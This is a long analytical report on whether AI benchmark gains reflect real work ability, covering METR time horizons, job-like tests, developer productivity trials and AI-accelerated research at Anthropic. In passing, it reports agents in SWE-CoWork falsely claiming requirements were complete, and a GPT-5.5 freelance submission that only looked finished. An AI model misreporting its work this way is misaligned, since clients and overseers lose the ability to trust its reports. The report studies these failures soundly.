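METR replies that it intends readers to take its error bars seriously, and that the long-run slope matters more than any one model's figure. Its tasks range in length by a factor of roughly 10,000, so even large errors at one end change the slope little. METR (2026) reported that enlarging the task set in January left the doubling time over the whole period at 196 days. By May, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The November update added much longer tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's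 Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Adding such tasks is expensive, because timing two people on each of 50 tasks that last 32 hours takes 3,200 hours of skilled work.

Ajeya Cotra's forecast shows how easy it is to read too much into one noisy figure. In January 2026 she guessed that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. When Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours within weeks, she wrote that her forecast already felt much too conservative. By November the top figure for public models was 27 hours, close to her original guess, though it was measured on different tasks.

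Estimates of how long a task a model can do can depend heavily on the tasks used to test it. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applied a method similar to METR's to a set of unusual machine-learning problems and got about 38 hours for Opus 4.6, three times METR's figure. The doubling time, 4.8 months, was much closer to METR's.

### From half the time to four times in five

Few people would hand over work to someone who fails half the time. METR therefore also publishes 80% horizons, which follow from the same curve:

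80% horizon = *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*)

If *β* is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. If *β* is 0.6, success falls off more gradually as tasks get longer, and the 80% horizon is a tenth of the 50% horizon. Opus 4.6 was close to the second case, with a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of a little over one hour.

Better results can lower a model's measured time horizon. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon rose to more than two hours. A few failures on very easy tasks had made the original fitted curve too flat. Lewis suspects the deeper cause is that METR combined a set of tasks lasting seconds with a set lasting minutes or hours, and that success falls at different rates in the two sets as tasks get longer.

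Experts who model the data more carefully disagree about the 80% figure. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* puts it roughly ten times lower than METR does, because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty and the hard ones lower the success rate. A statistician who works with METR replied that a similar statistical model had produced 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent AI models. The statistician's best guess was that the difference came from how tasks with only estimated human times were treated. At that point, these included roughly 25 of the 30 longest tasks.

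Even an 80% success rate is too low for some work. METR notes in its list of limitations that some tasks are worth automating only if the success rate is at least 98%. Measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with almost no marking errors, and no such set exists.

Converting one scale into another adds further error. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found that the 80% horizons people had extrapolated from Epoch index scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for its own internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam is criticizing the extrapolation, and METR's measured horizons could be accurate for its own tasks even if such conversions fail badly elsewhere.

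### Where the speed-up happened

If scores are rising faster than before, the optimist wager predicts that general ability is too. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for a speed-up since 2023 in four measures: Epoch's own index, METR's horizon on a logarithmic scale, a combined mathematics index, and an index based on WeirdML. It fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier models' results and checked how well each predicted the results of models released over the next six months.

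Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, fit those three best. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. A single straight line fit the fourth measure, WeirdML, best, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

The three measures that sped up concentrate on programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check and developers have focused their training. By contrast, WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setup that Epoch AI says has not been a focus of recent training. The researchers warn that performance may not have improved as quickly on tasks whose answers are harder to check. We would expect this pattern if developers train skills one by one. It doesn't rule out that a general ability also grew faster,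 because the study had no long-running measure outside programming and mathematics.

Lewis suggests that part of the speed-up may not be real. In METR's data, the share of tasks that models could do began to rise faster at about the point when they finished the very short tasks and moved on to the longer set. The Epoch index began to rise faster in 2024, when many new reasoning tests entered it. If the newer tasks separate models more sharply in both cases, steady progress would look like acceleration on both charts, and their agreement would be much weaker evidence than it seems. WeirdML would show no acceleration because it is a single test of one kind, so its exception fits both his explanation and Epoch AI's. Lewis describes his own evidence as far from conclusive.

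The shape of the recent trend is uncertain too. In the reanalysis that disputed the 80% horizons, steady exponential growth and faster-than-exponential growth fit METR's newer data about equally well. The 50% horizon reaches one month of human work in about September 2028 if growth is exponential, and in November 2027 under one version of faster-than-exponential growth. The two forecasts differ by more than two years on when the horizon will reach 125 years of work.

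These doubts apply to the most dramatic recent claim about speed. METR's central finding in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times and reports that Anthropic's progress on the Epoch index had doubled in speed. Ability is advancing twice as fast only if a point on that index means the same now as it did in 2024. METR had other evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how well the conclusion would hold without the index.

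## Whether high scorers can do open-ended work

Models that lead on exam-style benchmarks usually also lead on tests that resemble whole jobs, but they finish much less of the work than their exam scores might suggest. The size of the gap depends on the test. On two tests published within three weeks of each other in late 2026, the best models completed about 70% of the jobs on one and under 8% on the other.

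### Where the jobs come from and who marks them

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests models on tasks that professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote based on their own work. The full set has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. For 220 of them, experts in the same occupation compared a model's work with a professional's, spending over an hour on each comparison. The experts saw no labels, but they may have recognized some models by their style, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Claude Opus 4.1 did best in October 2025, matching or beating the professional 47.6% of the time. In Mercor's more recent comparison, five newer models scored between 79% and 86% on the public tasks, but those figures may not measure quite the same thing.

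When other experts reviewed the work on which GPT-5 had lost to a professional, they most often judged it acceptable but weaker than the professional's. About 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic".

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on 240 projects, most of them bought from freelancers who had already completed them. Each comes with the client's brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The projects cover fields including architecture, game development, video and data analysis, and took the freelancers a median of 11.5 hours. Three graders compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work.

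The first six AI agents succeeded on 0.8% to 2.5% of the projects. Some sent corrupted files, and others sent eight seconds of video when the client had asked for eight minutes. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, an update from the makers of the index, reports that Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%. Anthropic's figure for Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, is 41.3%.

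Mazeika and colleagues report that their graders agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that the grading was reliable, because nearly every project failed. Two graders who each accepted a random 3% of projects would also agree about 94% of the time. GDPval's experts, who faced much closer choices, agreed only 71% of the time.

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses software instead of human graders. A team led from the University of California, Berkeley, worked with more than 250 experts to build 1,490 tasks across 55 fields of computer-based work, drawing on projects that had taken the experts days or weeks. One task is to insert a running cheetah into a video of a different race, which involves tracking, cutting out, compositing and matching colours. Scripts usually check a basic requirement first, such as whether a cutting tool's path avoids collisions, and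 work that fails this check gets zero however good the rest is. In mid-2026 the best combination of model and software, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex, fully passed 24.0% of the tasks tested and none of the 38 hardest.

*ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) comes closest to testing a day of office work. It simulates 56 companies, each with nine business systems, a handbook and 15 colleagues. Over a nine-hour workday, the agent has to work out what it is responsible for, rearrange its work as new events come in, and run a project whose parts only colleagues can complete. Software counts a day as solved only if the agent met every responsibility and did nothing prohibited. Fable 5.2 solved 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models solved fewer than 20%.

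| Test | Source of tasks | Grader | Standard of success | First best score | Latest best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Professionals' own work | Experts, without labels | As good as a professional's work | 47.6% (October 2025) | 86.0% on public tasks, in Mercor's comparison |
| Remote Labor Index | Mostly past freelance projects | Three people | A reasonable client would accept it | 2.5% (October 2025) | 41.3% (November 2026) |
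| Agents' Last Exam | Experts' past projects | Mostly scripts | Full marks | 24.0% (mid-2026) | – |
| ORGWorld | Simulated companies | Software | Every duty met, nothing prohibited done | 69.6% (December 2026) | – |

### How much of the brief the model gets

In GDPval, each request contains the full context of the task, and experts rated 89% of the requests as well specified. Patwardhan and colleagues also tried requests less than half as long, which left out details such as where to find the data in the reference files, how to approach the problem and what format to use. GPT-5 did worse on these and had particular trouble working out the missing context.

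Each freelance brief in the Remote Labor Index contains enough information to finish the job, and Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that required talking to the client or working in a team. Sun and colleagues went further, because their scripts need something definite to check. They would reject "Design an RPG game with monsters", which is open-ended because the model has to invent the game. They would prefer a task that asks the model to reproduce an existing game, so that software can compare the maps and characters with the original.

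These three tests therefore consist mostly of long, realistic, well-specified problems. High scores would show that a model can do a lot of paid work once someone has explained it properly, but would be weaker evidence that it could find out what a client who gives vague instructions wants.

*SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) tests whether agents can do open-ended work in programming. Each of the 101 assignments starts with a handoff at a simulated company with 26 colleagues. The handoff averages a little over 200 words, and about six colleagues hold the important requirements (Cornelißen, 2026, *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team*). The agent has to question them, sort out contradictions and write the code, which hidden tests then check.

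The two leading models passed about 63% of the tests but completed fewer than 8% of the assignments. Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always asked the right colleague first about an item, but it obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. When a colleague put off answering, the model didn't follow up.

Supplying the missing information only partly solved the problem. When Xuan gave two models the complete requirements at the start, the share of tests they passed rose by about 16 percentage points, but the share of assignments they completed did not change. The models still left features unfinished, and 31% of the requirements that agents reported as complete failed their tests.

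ORGWorld also makes the agent discover its duties, yet Fable 5.2 did better on it than on the Remote Labor Index, which supplies the brief. An incomplete brief is therefore only one source of difficulty. Many freelance projects need visual judgement and specialised design software, while ORGWorld consists of procedures, messages and records, which language models handle well. Simulated colleagues may also be easier to work with than real ones. *CoworkerBench* (2026), a paper on a similar test, reports that ORGWorld's simulated colleagues follow scripts written in advance. This makes the results repeatable, but real colleagues misunderstand questions and change their minds for reasons that a script does not anticipate.

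### Whether every part must be right

A model that does most of each job can score very well or very badly, depending on whether the test gives partial credit:

| Test | Model | With partial credit | Everything right |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 | Claude Opus 5 | 77.7% | 44.3% |
| Agents' Last Exam, easiest tasks | GPT-5.5 in Codex | 64.7% | 38.1% |
| Agents' Last Exam, hardest tasks | GPT-5.5 in Codex | 11.2% | 0% |
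| SWE-CoWork | Two leading models | About 63% | Under 8% |

Another example is AA-Briefcase, a test by Artificial Analysis in which models piece together multi-week projects from thousands of emails, transcripts and other files. Fable 5 met more of the criteria than any other model but met all of them on only 3% of the tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*.

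Scoring by partial credit and scoring by finished tasks can rank the same model's settings differently. On the *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard, Opus 5 earned more partial credit at its "extra high" reasoning setting than at "high" (73.1% against 68.9%) but finished fewer tasks (33.3% against 36.9%).

Partial credit is the fairer measure if a person will check the work and finish it. Even then, the benefit can be surprisingly small. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated the time an expert needs when they try the model once, check the result and redo the whole task if it isn't good enough:

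*T* = *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*

Here *M* is the model's working time, *R* is the time spent checking, *w* is the chance that the result is good enough, and *H* is the time the expert would take alone. GPT-5 was about 90 times faster than the experts, who took an average of 404 minutes per task. But checking took 109 minutes, and GPT-5 succeeded only 39% of the time. The total is about 4 + 109 + 246 = 359 minutes, which is only 11% less than the expert would take alone. With GPT-4o, which succeeded 12.5% of the time, the expert would have finished sooner by working alone.

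With the same checking time, a model that succeeded 80% of the time would cut the total by more than half, to about 194 minutes. A perfect model would still leave 113 minutes, almost all of it spent checking. The formula somewhat understates how much time models save, since an expert can often repair a poor draft faster than they can start again. But it leaves out the harm from serious mistakes that the expert misses.

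### The arithmetic of long tasks

Long jobs can defeat a model that rarely makes a mistake. If a job has *n* steps, each succeeds with probability *p*, and one failure ruins the job, the chance of finishing it is *p*ⁿ:

| Success at each step | All 10 steps succeed | All 50 steps succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

A model that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes most ten-step jobs and hardly any fifty-step jobs. A small improvement in reliability can also greatly increase how many jobs it finishes. If an ORGWorld day contained 20 independent duties, a model that met each one 92% of the time would solve about 19% of the days, and one that met each 98.2% of the time would solve about 70%. Fable 5.2's large lead over most of its rivals could therefore reflect a fairly small difference in how reliably it does each duty.

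The formula is too pessimistic about most work because it assumes that nobody ever corrects an error. A programmer who writes a faulty line usually sees the program crash and fixes it. If a model makes an error at a share *e* of the steps and later corrects a share *r* of those errors, its chance of finishing the job becomes

(1 − *e*(1 − *r*))ⁿ

If a model makes an error on 5% of steps (*e*) and corrects 80% of its errors (*r*), only 1% of steps leave an uncorrected error. Its chance of completing fifty steps is then 61%, compared with 8% for a model with the same error rate that corrects none.

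Developers can improve this kind of recovery without changing the model. Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to turn its documents into images and look at them before submitting. It then inspected its work in 97% of runs, up from 15%, and the rate at which experts preferred its work to the professional's rose by five percentage points. For the updated Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety added a separate AI agent that opens the files as a demanding client would and sends the work back for revision. The Center found this useful because agents tend to overrate their own results.

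The formula is also too pessimistic when errors cluster in certain jobs. A model that made no errors on half of its jobs and succeeded at 90% of steps on the other half would still average 95% per step. But it would finish about 50% of fifty-step jobs, rather than the 8% the formula predicts, because it would complete every job in the error-free half.

Models can't always recover from their errors, though. A model can't unsend a confidential email, and in ORGWorld a single prohibited action loses the whole day. A model also can't correct an error it hasn't noticed, which is why the false reports of completion in SWE-CoWork matter so much. Xuan's experiment with complete requirements suggests that some faults persist for this reason. The success rate on each requirement rose from 63% to 79%. If each assignment had six independent requirements, that should have raised the share of completed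 assignments from about 6% to 24%. The share stayed the same, so the extra successes probably came in assignments that still failed another requirement.

Models don't consistently do worse on jobs that take people longer. On GDPval they did best on tasks that take professionals less than two hours, as we would expect if success depended mainly on the number of steps. On the Remote Labor Index, however, success stayed flat or rose slightly with the time the freelancer had needed. Human working time is a poor guide to difficulty across such varied work. Models can finish some digital art in minutes when a person would need hours, but they can't reliably transcribe a short piece of music. For this reason the Center for AI Safety decided not to calculate a time horizon from the index.

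### Whether the exam leaders come first

A model that scores much higher than another on exams usually does better at jobs too, but one that scores only slightly higher often doesn't. Newer models have generally done better than older ones both on exams and on the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. In Anthropic's comparison, Fable 5.2 leads on both Humanity's Last Exam and the freelance projects, but GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 change order between the two.

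Epoch AI has made a more direct comparison, using work its staff regularly do, such as designing graphics and planning research. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that in October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon were tied behind them. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led on Epoch's 11 work tasks, each meeting 65% of the marking criteria on average. GPT-6 Astra was thus a leader on both measures, but Fable 5.1 matched it on the work tasks despite ranking lower on the index.

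Tests that resemble jobs also disagree with one another:

| Model | Remote Labor Index | Agents' Last Exam |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 22.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 15.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 24.0% |

GPT-5.5 comes last on the freelance projects and first on Agents' Last Exam. It leads Fable 5 on the exam by about three tasks, which could easily be chance, but it leads Opus 4.8 by more. Differences in grading may explain part of the reversal. Scripts can check whether a file contains the right numbers, while freelance clients also care how a room or a ring looks. The Center for AI Safety also allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per freelance project, compared with $50 for the other two models.

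The test setup can also change how models rank. On Agents' Last Exam, GPT-5.4 passed 7.2% of the tasks in Codex and 20.5% in OpenClaw, another agent program. It beat Claude Opus 4.7 when both used OpenClaw, but lost to it when both used a simplified version the researchers had written. Sun and colleagues estimate that, among well-made setups, the choice of model still matters about three times as much as the choice of setup. A buyer choosing between two leading models for a job therefore has to test both with the software they will use.

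The drop from older tests to these ones ranges from a few points to more than sixty:

| Model | Older test | Test closer to a job | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | OSWorld-Verified, 83.5% | OSWorld 2.0, 20.6% | 63 |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | Terminal-Bench, 82% | Command-line tasks in Agents' Last Exam, 23.3% | 59 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Humanity's Last Exam, 74.2% | Remote Labor Index, 41.3% | 33 |
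| Claude Fable 5.2 | Humanity's Last Exam, 74.2% | ORGWorld, 69.6% | 5 |

Terminal-Bench is a set of tasks that models do by typing commands. Its drop is the most informative of the four because the same model used the same program for the same general kind of work, but completed less than a third as much when the tasks came from experts' real projects. The two rows for Fable 5.2 compare very different activities, so harder exam questions could make its drop disappear without any change to the model.

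The newest model has the smallest drops, as expected under the optimist wager. Fable 5.1 scored 48 points lower on the freelance projects than on the exam.

### Training for work tests

These tests are also benchmarks, so developers can prepare models for them. GDPval's 220 public tasks come with a free automated grader, which makes practice easy. The lower scores on Mercor's held-back tasks suggest that some developers may have prepared their models for the tests.

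For the other tests, Mazeika and colleagues published only 10 of their 240 projects, and Sun and colleagues released about a tenth of their tasks and plan to replace them regularly. This prevents a model from memorising the answers, but its developer can still train it on similar work. *OfficeTown* (2026) describes a way to produce such work in bulk. Its simulated professionals send requests, delegate jobs, review the results and ask for changes, and each decision affects what happens next. Training on data from these simulations improved models' scores on other benchmarks.

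Sun and colleagues want developers to aim for their test. They point out that progress in any field tends to speed up once it has a widely used benchmark with checkable answers, and they hope their exam will speed up progress in neglected professions. Clients of those professions would benefit, but the scores would then be a poor guide to how well AI performs in professions that still have no such test.

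Results within Agents' Last Exam look uneven across fields, which fits the skill-by-skill view. Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 come from different companies, yet both did best in computational mathematics and in agriculture and the environment, with average marks of roughly 55% to 85%, and worst in education, with less than 25%. Sun and colleagues think this partly reflects training, which covers work close to programming far more than other specialised work. About three quarters of the Opus 4.7 failures they examined came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. The model often lacked specialist knowledge and wrote a quick script instead of using the profession's own software.

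Scores have still risen quickly. The best result on the Remote Labor Index went from 2.5% to 41.3% in about 13 months, and the best on OSWorld 2.0 has more than doubled since June 2026. Some of the early rise on the Remote Labor Index came from better working conditions for the agents. By the time of Fable 5, they had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and the critic. The effects of these changes are hard to separate from those of better models, but a customer would benefit from both.

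Work that software can't grade well may be harder to train for. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the freelance projects and adjusted it until it matched human verdicts on older AI models' work. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while people had accepted 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but the 3D model was crude and misshapen, which a grader had to open the 3D model to discover. A developer that trained on such a judge's verdicts would partly be rewarding work that only looks finished.

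Epoch's tasks are a useful test because they came from its own ordinary work, so developers had little opportunity to prepare for them. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on the tasks in November. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two at the top of Epoch's capabilities index. Eleven tasks from one research organisation are a small sample, and other employers may accept less. Epoch has also described the tasks publicly, so later models may have been trained on similar ones.

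## Whether benchmark gains show up in real workplaces

Checking and repairing a model's work can use up much of the time it saves. METR, the non-profit that measures time horizons, has tried to measure whether AI saves professional programmers time overall. In its first trial, in early 2025, AI made them slower. That trial is now dated, but it shows how far people can misjudge AI's effect on their work.

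### Developers who felt faster but were slower

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 programmers who had spent an average of five years on the large open-source projects they maintained. Each programmer listed real jobs the project needed, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly chose, for each job, whether the programmer could use AI. Because the programmers set the list beforehand, they could not look more productive by splitting one job into three.

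The developers completed 246 jobs, averaging about two hours each. When they could use AI, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The trial measured

*S* = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

so a negative *S* is a saving. The result was +19%. A job that would have taken an hour took about 71 minutes.

The developers had forecast a time saving of 24%, and after the study they still believed they had saved 20%. Economists had forecast a saving of 39%, and machine-learning experts 38%. The developers were fairly good at judging how long a job would take, with a correlation of about 0.6 between their forecasts and the actual times, so their mistake was specifically about the effect of AI.

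Screen recordings showed that with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, reviewing the AI's work and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found support for five: excessive optimism about AI, the developers' deep familiarity with their projects, the size and complexity of those projects, unreliable output, and unwritten knowledge that the AI lacked. Several of these apply mainly to experts working on big, old projects, so the same tools might have saved a lot of time on a small new one.

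### What went wrong with the second trial

METR started a larger trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) published the results in February and called them an unreliable signal of AI's current effect:

| Group | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
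| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both intervals from the second trial include zero, so the figures alone don't establish that AI saved time.

METR's main worry was that some developers and tasks were missing from the study. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably led more developers to refuse.

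Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take an hour by hand, and AI halves the time for three of them. Across all ten, AI saves 15% of the time. If the developer withholds two of those three from the trial, the measured saving across the remaining eight is only about 6%.

The study also had smaller problems. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI condition. Others had trouble saying how long a task took because they worked on something else while an agent ran. Some wrote better documentation or more tests in one condition than in the other.

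METR concluded that its estimates were probably a lower bound, and that AI was likely saving developers more time in early 2026 than it had a year earlier. It described the data as very weak evidence for the size of that change. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and found a 6% speed-up overall, but 12% on tasks that the developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. This supports METR's view that the missing tasks lowered the estimate, but it can't show by how much, because developers may have withheld the tasks where AI helped most.

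### Code that passes the tests but not the review

Coding benchmarks usually grade a model's work by running tests on it. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared that method with human review of the same code. In the first trial, Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two projects. The model passed the original programmers' tests, which it hadn't seen, 38% of the time. METR staff then read 15 of its submissions and judged that the projects could not have used any of them without changes.

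Four of the 15 had passed every test. None of them included adequate tests of its own, three lacked proper documentation, three had formatting or similar errors, and two had other problems that made the code hard to maintain. The code in one of the four didn't do its main job correctly.

METR estimated that a submission that had passed the tests would take 26 minutes to repair, while people had taken 78 minutes on average to do the tasks themselves. A passing submission should therefore save a developer time, even counting the time spent reading it. Yet developers in the trial lost time with similar models. Most submissions failed the tests, and the repair estimates came from METR staff who didn't maintain the projects and called their estimates very rough.

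In a March 2026 follow-up, METR (2026) had four people who did maintain the projects review 296 changes that AI had written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems. The maintainers didn't know who or what had written each change. METR also included 47 changes written by people, all of which the projects had adopted, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a raw rate of 34% became 50%.

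Even with this allowance for fussy reviewers, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Models scored on average 24 points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic grader. Acceptance also seemed to rise about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores, but most of that difference disappears when the comparison includes only the leading model of each period.

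The automatic score doesn't measure whether a change follows the project's conventions, whether the next programmer can understand it, or whether it breaks something the tests don't cover. People who use the tools are familiar with these faults. Dubach, a blogger, cites a 2025 survey by the programmers' site Stack Overflow in which 66% of respondents named answers that were "almost right but not quite" as their top frustration.

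Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI has found that some reject valid solutions because the tests were written to check one particular change. This was rare in METR's sample, where only one of 27 problems had a solution that failed the tests but that maintainers would have accepted.

METR doesn't treat its result as a limit on what models can do, because each model had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally get comments and try again. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the rejections. The result does show that someone who takes a score of 60% on this benchmark to mean "solves 60% of real problems" will expect too much from a model working alone.

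### Larger gains from looser measurements

Studies other than trials have reported much bigger gains. METR (2026) analysed 5,305 transcripts from January of seven of its technical staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. An AI model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful parts of the work by hand. METR divided this estimate by the time each person had actively spent, and found time savings of 1.5 to 13 times.

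The study treats these figures as a soft upper limit. People use an agent on tasks where they expect it to help, so the transcripts leave out the rest of the job. If someone spends four hours coding four times as fast and four hours in meetings, they do 20 hours' worth of work in eight, an overall speedup of 2.5 times. Some of the work also has little value. For one staff member, nearly half of the estimated time went to changes they would not have made without AI.

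The person with the largest time saving ran more than two agents at once on average, while the others mostly used one. Trials that time each job separately may not measure this kind of gain.

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) also asked 349 technical workers how AI affected their speed and the value of their work. The median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast, but the median estimates for value were only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. The two can differ because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher might build an interactive chart in an hour that would once have taken a week, but the chart adds little value if the project didn't need it.

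METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they remembered the first trial. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who did may have been unusually enthusiastic about AI.

### Inside the AI companies

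The leading laboratories have used AI longer and more intensively than almost anyone, so any gains should appear there early. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, inferred from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output, but others at METR disagree.

Much depends on how code turns into research. A standard formula from economics is

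*output* = *C*ˢ × *R*¹⁻ˢ

where *C* is the amount of code, *R* is everything else that research needs, and *s* is the weight of coding. If *s* is a third, eight times as much code exactly doubles the output. But that assumes the new code is as good and as concise as the old. In METR's first trial, developers with AI wrote 47% more lines for the same amount of expected work, even though they took longer. If the same padding inflated Anthropic's figure, the gain would fall from 2 to about 1.8.

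Counting code also misses other kinds of work. When Anthropic sorted Claude Code sessions by purpose, 17% were for operating software, 14% for planning or exploring and 13% for producing analysis or prose.

Epoch AI studied 7,524 changes to the public repository for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so that it wouldn't have to rely on a company's own count. Three AI models estimated how long each change would take an engineer without AI. On a small but growing share of days, a contributor produced more than 24 hours' worth of work by these estimates. Someone had accepted each change, which is a stricter standard than passing tests. But METR warns that maintainers' standards may shift as agents write and review more of the code.

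METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they interviewed about 15 people and examined internal data. They found that progress was about twice as fast as before. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the speed-up on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index fell from 1.9 times to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain Anthropic's speed-up, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI.

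This workplace evidence is unusual because the laboratory's product is a model, which METR judged largely by its benchmark scores. The finding is therefore good evidence that AI helps a laboratory raise scores, but all the doubts about how useful higher scores are elsewhere also apply to it.

Anthropic has reasons to report both large and small gains from AI. It sells Claude Code, so large gains are good advertising, but its safety policy sets a warning threshold for automated research, which is a reason to keep the official figure down. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called a total above two plausible. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*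 (2026), the reviewers thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold.

METR took no payment for the assessment, though it used Anthropic's models for free and let the company redact the report. It has been willing to disagree with Anthropic. In a review earlier in the year, METR (2026) judged that the company hadn't adequately supported its February claim that its models posed very little risk of this kind.

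The estimates for programmers and researchers vary enormously. To compare them, the table converts the trial results into speeds by dividing 1 by 1 + *S*:

| Evidence | Period | Basis | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's first trial | February–June 2025 | Random assignment | 0.84 times |
| METR's second trial, new developers | From August 2025 | Random assignment, with tasks missing | 1.04 times |
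| METR's second trial, returning developers | From August 2025 | Random assignment, with tasks missing | 1.22 times |
| METR's survey | Early 2026 | Workers' estimates of value | 1.4 to 2 times |
| METR's transcripts | January 2026 | An AI model's estimates of time saved | 1.5 to 13 times |
| Anthropic's code | April–June 2026 | Code merged per day | 8 times |

The gains get larger towards the bottom, where the evidence is mostly newer and the controls are looser. Better models or weaker methods could explain the increase.

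### From one team to a whole economy

As Barton noted, gains like these have not yet clearly shown up in US productivity figures. Gains limited to a few jobs could be too small to see there. The share of a country's working hours that AI saves is roughly the share of hours in the affected jobs multiplied by the fraction of time saved in those jobs. If programmers account for 3% of all hours and AI saves them a third of their time, the country saves 1% of its hours. Normal fluctuations in productivity could easily hide a saving of that size spread over two years. If AI saved a third of the time in jobs that make up a third of all hours, the total saving would be about 11%, which would be very hard to miss.

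Flat national figures are therefore compatible with large gains in programming. They are some evidence against firms having already made similar gains across office work in general, which would be closer to broad competence. They don't rule out such gains if firms used the models differently.

Adoption is hard to measure even in software. In February, METR estimated that Claude Code had authored about 4% of code changes on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. That figure leaves out code written by other companies' agents and code that people copy from a chatbot and submit under their own names.

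### Three explanations of the gap

Test scores have risen much faster than any carefully measured gain at work. Models may lack an ability that the tests don't measure, organisations may be slow to adopt them, or the workplace studies may be out of date. Each explanation predicts something different:

| Explanation | What we should see if it is right |
|---|---|
| Missing ability | Current models fail at certain kinds of work, even with skilled users and good instructions |
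| Slow adoption | The same model helps some users far more than others, and gains grow with practice |
| Outdated measurements | The gap shrinks when researchers repeat a study with newer models |

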